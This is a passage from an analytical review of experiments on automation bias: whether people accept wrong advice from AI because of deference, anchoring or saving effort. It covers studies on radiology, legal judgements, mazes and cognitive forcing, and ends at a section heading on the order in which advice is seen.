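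The pilots could feel this evidence in the aircraft's movement, so failing to open a display or glance at a gauge can't explain their errors. They may have been too busy to notice the movement, or they may have noticed it and believed the aid instead. Movement is harder to interpret than a number, so giving it less weight than the aid's advice could sometimes be reasonable. Showing that the pilots gave it too little weight would require knowing how accurately they could identify the ice from the movement alone.

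## Identical advice from a person or a machine

Researchers can test whether deference to machines explains automation bias by giving everyone the same advice and varying only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or a machine. If deference is the cause, people should accept wrong advice more often under the machine label. Explanations based on anchoring or effort predict no difference, so finding none would favour explanations that apply to any advice, though it wouldn't show which of them is right.

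If people follow the advice equally often under either label, that doesn't rule out deference. A junior doctor might defer equally to an AI and to a senior colleague, and make the same mistake with either. The test shows only whether people defer more to the machine than to the particular person it is compared with.

### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran this test with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases online, each with an X-ray, a short clinical description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received accurate advice on six cases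 and inaccurate advice on two, chosen at random. They rated the quality of the advice and made a final diagnosis.

Radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 37.5% better. Differences in case difficulty can't explain these gaps, because the same cases came with accurate advice for some physicians and inaccurate advice for others. But no one diagnosed cases without advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of accurate advice with the harm of inaccurate advice, as in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues.

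The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have anchored on the suggested diagnosis and then looked for features that fitted it. Either anchoring or saving effort would explain why the label didn't matter, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

The null result is also imprecise. In both groups, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis in the published regression are about 1.4 times as high under one label as under the other. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.86 to 2.2. If half of the radiologists would diagnose a case correctly under one label, 46% to 69% might do so under the other.

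Gaube and colleagues also report that some physicians were consistently susceptible to wrong advice. About 28% of radiologists got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong, and another 28% got both right. This split is poor evidence that some radiologists are habitually deferential, because with only two cases each, a similar split would appear even if all of them were equally susceptible. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right.

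### Rating advice and following it

The label did affect how the radiologists rated the advice. They rated it about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, roughly half the penalty they gave to advice that was actually wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no sign in the diagnoses that radiologists resist AI advice, although a researcher who had collected only ratings would have concluded that they do. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in opinion may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought.

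The label that gets higher ratings also varies between experiments. In a later one, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI. They received only correct advice, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance.

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour outside medicine. In their first study, 196 people read about a parole request and an insanity plea, and rated their support for granting each on a 100-point scale. They then read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and answered again. The arguments moved their answers by 5 to 9 points on average, with no significant difference between the advisers. In the parole case, the data were about four times as likely if the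 label made no difference to persuasion as if it did, which is stronger evidence of no difference than a non-significant result alone. The evidence from the insanity plea was inconclusive.

Participants nevertheless approved of the AI less, by about 8 points in the parole case (which could be due to chance) and 10 in the other. Their approval of an adviser was almost unrelated to how much they changed their opinions. In a second study, 211 people heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI, and again neither was detectably more persuasive. Participants considered the AI slightly less competent and reliable than the human, but much less ethical and sincere.

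These advisers gave reasons, and the researchers chose cases in which either decision was defensible, so people may have changed their minds because the argument was good. The fact that both advisers were equally persuasive therefore doesn't show that people would accept a wrong answer given without reasons as often from a person as from a machine.

Members of the public also rated medical advice lower when they thought an AI was involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 1,050 people in one experiment and 1,230 in another the same four exchanges between a patient and an online health service. A physician had checked and edited answers written with ChatGPT, but the label named a physician, an AI or both as the source. Participants rated the answers less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned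 AI, even if it also named a physician.

In the second experiment, participants who saw the AI label were also less willing to follow the advice than those who saw the physician label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.31, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 59% of the time. But when Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group.

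Saving a link to a service shows curiosity about it, but doesn't show that someone would follow its advice. The participants were also reading about somebody else's health, and the advice was sound. The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically consider an AI a better source than a doctor, but they can't show whether people would follow an AI's bad advice.

### Expert systems and a legal case

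Participants in the 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues considered expert systems more objective than human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice took the form of the program's rules and they believed an expert system had given it. If labeling advice as a machine's makes a problem look easy, people may put less work into it, so deference could be one reason they save effort.

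Dijkstra then examined how people responded to an expert system's wrong advice in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999). Thirty-six participants always agreed with it, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

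In *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), participants considering legal cases agreed with a system's wrong advice 79% of the time, even though they also had a correct analysis by an attorney. The experiment doesn't test whether they trusted the advice because it came from a machine, since the attorney and the system gave different advice. Participants might have found the wrong analysis more convincing whoever had written it. Swapping the names on the two analyses for half of the participants would show how much the machine's status contributed.

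The comparison between the two groups has another weakness, because participants' own answers determined which group they were in. Someone who only wanted to finish quickly would also agree every time, report little effort and remember little, without particularly trusting expert systems.

### When the label changes what people do

The clearest evidence that a label can affect behaviour comes from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022). Participants recruited online answered 32 questions of one type, such as which of two periods a painting came from. They marked their confidence on a slider, saw advice and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The advice was based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but an icon labelled it as coming from a person or a computer. The researchers told both groups that the source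 was 80% accurate.

The table shows how often people changed their answer by more than a small threshold after seeing the advice.

| Task | Changed after advice from people | Changed after advice from an AI | Expected to do better at the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Income from census details | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
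| Sarcasm in online comments | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

Anchoring can't produce these differences, because the position of the advice on the slider was the same under both labels. A general tendency to obey machines can't produce them either, because it would have made the AI more influential on sarcasm too. The results fit the version of the authority explanation in which people defer to whichever source they think is more accurate. People who expected their source to do better were more likely to change their answers.

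These expectations mattered even though both groups had read that the advice was 80% accurate. Participants may have paid little attention to that figure, or trusted their own sense of what computers are good at. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with a stated accuracy of 65% or 95%. The relationship between expectations and changing an answer disappeared at 65% and reversed at 95%, so it is less secure than the main result suggests.

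Among people who changed which option they favoured, the label made no detectable difference to how far their answers moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then decide how much weight to give it, and that the source affects only the first decision. This is plausible, but comparing only people who changed their answers loses some of the benefit of random assignment. An AI label might lead some hesitant people to move a little, which would lower the group's average and hide larger movements by the others in it.

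Even where people preferred the AI, they changed their answers nearly as often for advice from other people. The label accounted for about six points out of roughly 50. These figures count right and wrong advice together, so they measure reliance rather than overreliance. On the painting task, accuracy improved more when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI (11.8 points compared with 7.1), because the advice was better than people's own first answers.

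The experiment by Gaube and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of six percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 56% requires about 1,080 independent judgements under each label. Even with both groups of physicians combined, the experiment had about 265 diagnoses with wrong advice under each label. Its null result is therefore compatible with the small effect in the table.

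Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who judged from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real AI model. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when the advice was labelled "AI" and 29.8% when it was labelled "human". The researchers point out that a doctor normally knows and trusts the colleague who gives advice, while the human adviser in the experiment was anonymous.

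Amiot and colleagues found a much larger effect. They used a messaging service to ask 48 people 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half of the participants thought they were chatting with a bot and half with a researcher, but a person sent the messages in both cases. The assistant challenged some of the participants' answers, regardless of whether they were right. People changed 63.7% of the challenged answers when they thought the assistant was a bot and 31% when they thought it was human. When the challenge came with no hint, the figures were 50% and 12.8%.

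A challenge with no hint doesn't suggest a new answer, so participants had nothing to anchor on. They rated the two assistants as almost equally helpful (6.67 and 6.75 out of 10), but gave way to the bot twice as often. The radiologists had shown the opposite pattern, with different ratings and similar behaviour, so ratings are evidently a poor guide to what people will do.

But the assistants differed in more than their labels. The bot replied in about two seconds and the human in about 12. The human also had a photograph, a profile and more varied phrasing. People might think that software that instantly rejects an answer has checked it against a stored solution, but that a researcher who asks "are you sure?" may be testing their confidence.

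Participants with the bot might also have assumed that the study was about the bot and that they were supposed to follow its advice. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because the participants who followed the bot most thought they had scored worse. That isn't a strong reply, since someone can cooperate with an experimenter while suspecting that doing so lowers their score.

### Why the findings conflict

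Researchers call a preference for advice from machines "algorithm appreciation" and a reluctance to use it "algorithm aversion". The best-known evidence for appreciation comes from Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises their 2019 finding as people being more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a person. The best-known evidence for aversion is a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm outperformed humans.

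The findings disagree partly because the studies compared AI with different kinds of people. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared it with ordinary people, while the experiments with X-rays and medical questions compared it with professionals. An AI that seems more expert than a stranger on the internet may seem no more expert than an experienced radiologist. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation. It combined 129 datasets on advice-taking in general and found that information about the advice's likely quality was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it.

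An experimenter can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being a machine by giving the same advice one of four labels: an expert person, a novice person, a well-tested program or an untested one. Suppose people accept wrong advice 60% of the time from both the expert and the well-tested program, and 40% of the time from the other two. They would then be deferring to expertise, and it would make no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from a machine. If they accepted wrong advice ten percentage points more often from each program than from the corresponding person, the machine label would be increasing their deference.

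The type of task also matters. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need a personal touch. Otherwise, they preferred humans. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks where people preferred AI. Recognising sarcasm also fits this pattern, since people thought other people were better at it.

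But the division between objective and subjective tasks has exceptions. According to Amiot and colleagues, Logg's participants relied more on an algorithm than on people even when predicting whether two people would be attracted to each other. The human being compared with the machine also varies with the task. Someone with a medical question will usually compare an AI with a doctor, while someone guessing a city from a photograph will compare it with people like themselves.

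Dietvorst's finding suggests that seeing a machine make mistakes could turn appreciation into aversion. People could react this way without being prejudiced against machines. Suppose they think any adviser has a 10% chance of being hopeless, meaning it is right half the time. Suppose they also expect a competent machine to be right 98% of the time and a competent person 80% of the time. The table applies Bayes' rule to a single mistake.

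| | Machine | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected accuracy before any mistake | 93% | 77% |
| Chance that the adviser is hopeless after one mistake | 74% | 22% |
| Expected accuracy after one mistake | 63% | 73% |

Before the mistake, the expectations match those of the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment. After one mistake, the machine is rated below the person, because even competent people sometimes make mistakes but competent machines shouldn't. This reasoning wouldn't justify ignoring an algorithm after a long record showed that it was better, which is why Dietvorst's result looks like a bias.

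Experiments therefore differ partly because participants learn different things from them. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants never found out which advice was wrong, whereas a radiologist who recognised a mistaken diagnosis immediately learned something about its supposed source.

Averages across many experiments hide these differences. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion varied with the subject and with the words used for the AI, and they argue that it is often an artefact of study methods. Such an average is weak evidence about automation bias because it includes many studies of consumer preferences.

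The gap between opinion and behaviour cannot explain every conflict either. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. It reports that those who had to decide strongly preferred human advice. If ratings alone exaggerated aversion to AI, the preference should have been weaker in that group.

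Recent experiments with advice from language models mostly find that people prefer advice labelled as coming from a human expert. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert's label than with no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) links such labels mainly to how knowledgeable people think the source is. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants considered advice from a nurse more credible and more worth taking than advice from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than who gave it. These experiments measured how people judge advice, so they don't show what people would do when it is wrong, but they do count against the idea that an AI label alone impresses people.

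### What else a label changes

Labelling advice as coming from a person or a machine can change how accurate people think it is, which makes it hard to test whether they comply with a machine regardless of its accuracy. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, stating that both sources were 80% accurate didn't equalise participants' expectations. An experimenter could instead let participants watch both sources answer the same 50 practice questions and make the same mistakes, then check that participants gave similar estimates of each source's accuracy. If participants still accepted more wrong advice from the machine, it would probably not be because they thought the machine was more accurate.

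Even when the advice is identical, people might follow the machine because they expect it to take some of the blame, or because relying on it feels fairer than relying on a colleague. Either motive would produce the same behavior as deference to an authority.

Participants can also react strongly to the label in opposite directions, leaving no average difference. If an AI label raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 65% in half of the participants and lowers it to 35% in the others, the overall rate remains 50%. Researchers could look for this by asking participants about their attitudes to AI some weeks beforehand, or by giving each participant enough wrong advice under both labels to estimate that person's preference.

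All of these experiments concern advice that people can see, so they bear on commission errors much more than on omission errors. Skitka's flight simulator could be used to test omission errors. The experimenter would tell half of the students that software was watching the gauges and the other half that a student in the next room was watching them. In both groups, the same program would decide which events to announce. If both groups missed unannounced events equally often, having something else to do would be a better explanation than the status of machines. If the students who were told about software missed more, the experimenter would still have to find out whether they thought it was more reliable than a student.

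## Changing the cost of checking the advice

If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should follow it more often when checking takes more work and less often when mistakes have worse consequences, even if the advice, its source and its accuracy stay the same. People who defer to the machine's authority have no reason to change in either case, because they would also trust it to help them avoid a serious mistake. Changing how much work a check takes therefore separates the effort and authority explanations more directly than changing the advice's label does. When people have several tasks, the attention explanation predicts the same result as the effort explanation, so the most informative experiments give them only one.

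An experimenter can make it harder to find out that the advice is wrong, or harder to reject it afterwards.

### An extra step for rejecting advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, made wrong advice harder to reject. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions "according to the AI", which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the AI's figures themselves. They randomly assigned some workers to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.

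The AI's figures for the first three tables were all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

Workers who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but did not differ in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, time spent and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues plot the changes in the two kinds of error without giving percentages and describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

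These results don't seem to come from workers checking less. Someone who accepted every figure without reading the tables would get three out of seven right, or 43%, so replacing checks with blind acceptance should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy instead rose by two points, so the fall in wrong rejections must have outweighed the rise in wrong acceptances. If the share of wrong figures that workers accepted rose by 3 percentage points, for example, the share of right figures they rejected must have fallen by almost 9 points.

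The workers may have read the tables just as carefully but wanted stronger evidence before choosing the answer that required typing, in which case they would have been saving effort on the correction rather than on the check. Or the extra step may have made some workers check more. Those about to reject a correct figure may have gone back to the table for a replacement, found the same number and changed their minds. Overriding a warning also took an extra step in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

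The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as an example of mental shortcuts producing automation bias. Its summary mentions that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, but omits that they also rejected fewer right ones. The experiment is good evidence that a little extra effort changes which button people press, but much weaker evidence that it stops them from checking the suggestions.

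Workers caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or an invented value, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They may have avoided these harder checks, or they may have tried to apply the rules and got them wrong. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, which could have shown how many workers were able to find these errors.

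### Attitudes towards AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

Effort alone can't explain this result, because typing a number takes an enthusiast as much work as it takes a sceptic. But enthusiasts may expect fewer errors, which would give them less reason to check, under the rule for when checking is worthwhile. Ibrahim and colleagues describe work that models reliance in this way, as depending on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. So people may still be weighing the work of checking against the errors they expect to catch.

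That broader account overlaps with the version of the authority explanation in which people defer to whatever they believe is more accurate. The relationship between attitudes and errors persisted after Beck and colleagues adjusted for how long each worker took, which favours the authority explanation. If enthusiasts made more errors only because they checked less, comparing workers who spent similar amounts of time should have removed much of the difference. But time on a web page is a crude measure of checking, because a worker can leave the page open and do something else.

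The experiment did not assign workers their attitudes to AI, so people who dislike AI may also be more careful readers. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which lowered their accuracy only slightly because most of the scored figures were wrong. If sceptics accepted 5 percentage points fewer of the wrong figures than enthusiasts but rejected 4 points more of the right ones, they would be about 1 point more accurate over these seven tables. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be about 3.6 points less accurate.

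### Mazes with easy and difficult checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how hard it was to find out whether the advice was wrong. In five studies with 731 people, participants chose which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

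The mazes varied in difficulty, with grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its proposed path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Participants could see this mistake by following the highlighted path, but they had to trace the written directions square by square to find it.

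Without a path to check, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The table gives the effects of adding a path, making the path easier to read, and paying more for correct answers. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, since one interval extends past 150 and can't be in percentage points. The last column converts them into percentages for a person who would otherwise accept 60% of wrong suggestions.

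| Change | Maze | Reduction in log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (95% interval) | A rate of 60% would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted path instead of no path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 56% |
| Highlighted path instead of no path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 38% |
| Highlighted path instead of no path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 21% |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 23% |
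| Highlighted path instead of written path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 23% |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 37% |

Comparing highlighted paths with written ones tests the effect of checking effort better than comparing highlighted paths with no paths, because both kinds of path contain the same information. Participants had only one job, so competing tasks can't explain the difference. The AI and its suggestions were also the same, so the AI's authority is unlikely to explain it. But a person who tries to follow written directions across a 50 by 50 grid may lose their place, decide that they can't tell whether the suggestion is right, and accept it. Their errors would then come from failing at a difficult check instead of avoiding it.

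The bonus avoids this problem because it doesn't make a maze easier to solve. The 114 participants in that study worked through one block of mazes for 1 cent each and another for 50 cents each, in random order, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent block. So they could have avoided at least some of their errors at the lower rate by trying harder. Everyone experienced both rates, which may have exaggerated the effect, since 1 cent seems especially small next to 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point.

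The fifth study measured how much people valued an easier way to check the AI's advice. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. The difference in credits changed after each choice until it settled. On medium mazes, participants would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. That was worth just under 2 cents, but it shows that they noticed the saving in effort.

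This addition is useful because a cost-benefit account can otherwise be made to fit almost any result. The researchers predicted that a highlighted path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but it did not clearly do so, and they suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough. They may be right, but their argument would be stronger if they had measured how much effort the highlighting saved before they saw the result.

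In a small exploratory study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, which made the AI's mistake hard to miss. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. But each saw only three, so even if the true acceptance rate were 5%, a study this size would find no acceptances about one time in ten. The result resembles the findings from Skitka's scenarios, where people did not generally prefer the computer once they saw the contradiction. It is weaker evidence against the authority explanation than it looks, because the system itself marked the mistake, and even a deferential person might have taken the blue line as a reason to reject the exit.

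### Explanations that fail to make checking easier

Explaining the advice often does not reduce overreliance. It should if making advice easier to check reduces overreliance, since an explanation tells people where to look. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a version of a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. People finished faster with explanations and were often more accurate overall, but they did not find the task any less demanding.

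Accuracy and overreliance can rise together if an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and people accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten points, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, but they also accept 50% of the wrong advice instead of 40%.

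The shorter times could mean that people checked the advice more quickly, as the designer intended, or that they skipped the checks. Finishing times alone don't show which happened. The effort explanation is compatible with both, because people may also save effort by taking the mere presence of the system's explanation as a sign that the system is reliable, and not reading it.

Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar result in an experiment with physicians. Those who saw local explanations, which give reasons for a particular diagnosis, were right 92.8% of the time when the AI was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. With global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. Local explanations also led physicians to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was correct.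 They seem to have made the diagnosis easier to accept, even though pointing to the evidence for a diagnosis should make it easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that a cost-benefit account would predict such failures, because reading the explanation often takes as much work as doing the task. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, a person who wants to check the total still has to guess the calories in each ingredient, which is the original problem. A maze is unusual because a person can see at a glance that a suggested path is wrong if it crosses a wall.

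Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw a similar distinction in a review of experiments that mostly involve language models. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also note that nearly all of the experiments measured reliance, but fewer measured whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. In most of this research, then, researchers have to infer from the final decision whether people checked the answer, which is the step the effort explanation is about.

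The review also compares two kinds of warning. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they responded to its diagnostic advice, but describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three different kinds of task. Effort could explain the difference. To act fully on a general warning about 100 answers, a person has to check all 100, but if they know that most of the errors are in one group of 20, they can catch most of the errors by checking only those 20. Such a description also lowers people's opinion of the AI on those 20 answers, so the authority explanation would also predict the improvement.

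### Cognitive forcing

Designers can add a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, rather than making the advice easier to check. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

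The analysis included 199 participants, each of whom used two of the study's designs. Some designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The cognitive forcing designs gave the same explanation, but participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Other participants worked without AI. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

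| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions did not improve. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Some of the reduction in overreliance may therefore have come from people rejecting more advice, right or wrong, rather than getting better at recognising wrong advice.

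Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as making it take more effort to rely on the AI. On that interpretation, the experiment would be further evidence for the effort explanation, but each forcing step also changes something besides effort.

Waiting gives people 30 seconds with the photograph and nothing else to do, which should reduce errors of attention. They may also form their own answer in that time and anchor on it. If they can answer before the advice appears, getting the advice takes them up to 30 seconds longer. If they have to sit through the delay anyway, copying the advice is as easy as it would be without the delay, so an improvement would favour attention or anchoring over effort as the explanation. The on-screen message, "AI is processing the image", could also change what people think of the AI, since a slow machine may seem either thorough or incompetent.

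Asking for the advice takes a single click, so the button hardly tests the effect of effort. Its main effect is that some people may never see the suggestion. They can't anchor on it or defer to it, and if they choose the same wrong ingredient, the study counts the coincidence as overreliance. To learn why the button helps, a researcher would have to report separately on people who clicked and people who didn't. Those groups would differ in other ways too, because people unsure of their answer have more reason to click.

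Answering first is no better at isolating effort, since the attention and anchoring explanations also predict an improvement.

The three steps did not differ significantly, but the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between two of them, because only about 44 people used each one, with three wrong suggestions per person. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that all three work by getting people to think about the meal before they see an answer.

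People who enjoy demanding mental work seem to have gained more from cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on a questionnaire about this trait. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved by about 20 points at identifying the ingredient alone. Forcing people to pause may thus be enough for the easier part of a problem, while the harder part still depends on whether they want to solve it.

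More recent work makes it less likely that cognitive forcing helps simply by increasing effort; what people think about evidently matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both was no better and may have been worse, although it involved the most thinking. Participants nevertheless considered the questions about changing a step more helpful than those about assumptions.

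Extra steps can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who see too many warnings. Repeating a step for every piece of advice takes effort that people might otherwise have spent on checking.

A purer test of effort would make checking optional. Everyone would immediately see the AI's suggestion and a button that reveals the carbohydrate content of each ingredient. The figures would appear after one second for half of the participants and after 15 seconds for the other half. If people with the longer delay opened the figures less often and accepted more wrong suggestions, the longer wait would be the only plausible reason. Replacing the delay with a short arithmetic problem would show whether people avoid mental work as they avoid waiting.

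### Stakes, time limits and people who care about the task

The effect of money found in the maze study has not appeared in every experiment. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. For a worker with an average chance of winning, the offer was worth 7.5 pence on top of a fee of £1.95. In the maze study, participants could earn about $4 from the better-paid block, as much as the standard fee for the other studies, and every correct answer counted. The two results are therefore compatible, and the maze study is the better test of whether stakes matter. Agarwal and colleagues also found no significant difference when they paid radiologists for accuracy, but those radiologists were already giving the AI too little weight.

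A bonus also can't help people who are already doing their best. Beck and colleagues suggest that this was true of their workers, some of whom wrote to say they found the task interesting.

Time limits also make checking harder, but they are no better than cognitive forcing for testing whether people rely on advice to save effort, because they affect attention and anchoring too. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Rastogi and colleagues attributed greater reliance under time limits to anchoring, although the effort explanation also predicts that result.

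Most of these participants were online workers with nothing at stake beyond a small payment, which may exaggerate the role of effort. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't had all tested specialists on tasks that resembled their own work. Of the studies that found bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave specialists an unfamiliar task, and three that matched specialists with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research may have come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

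The effort explanation would predict this, but specialists also know more than online workers and may trust a machine's advice less in their own field. Studies of specialists also tend to be small, which makes a real bias easier to miss. Professional interest doesn't always prevent automation bias either. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists often made mistakes when the AI did.

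An experimenter could separate motive from knowledge by giving radiologists the same images and the same wrong suggestions, and telling a random half that their readings would go into the patients' records. Because the split is random, skill could not explain a difference between the halves. The difference could arise because a mistake would do more harm, which makes checking more worthwhile, or because the radiologists expect to have to answer for it.

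## Advice before or after the person's own judgement

If people anchor on the first value they see, an AI's number should affect their final answer more when they see it before making their own judgement than after. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly should reach the same answer either way, because the order doesn't change the evidence.

But people may also anchor on their own first answer. Suppose pathologists working alone would estimate that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, an AI estimates 60%, and the two are equally accurate, so the best final answer is 50%. Suppose also that pathologists who see the AI's estimate first settle on 54%, and those who answer first settle on 43%. Of the 11-point gap, 4 points come from sticking too closely to the AI's estimate and 7 from sticking too closely to their own. The gap alone doesn't show how much each error contributes, and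 making everyone answer first would replace a 4-point error with a 7-point one.

### Veterinary radiologists who saw the AI first or second

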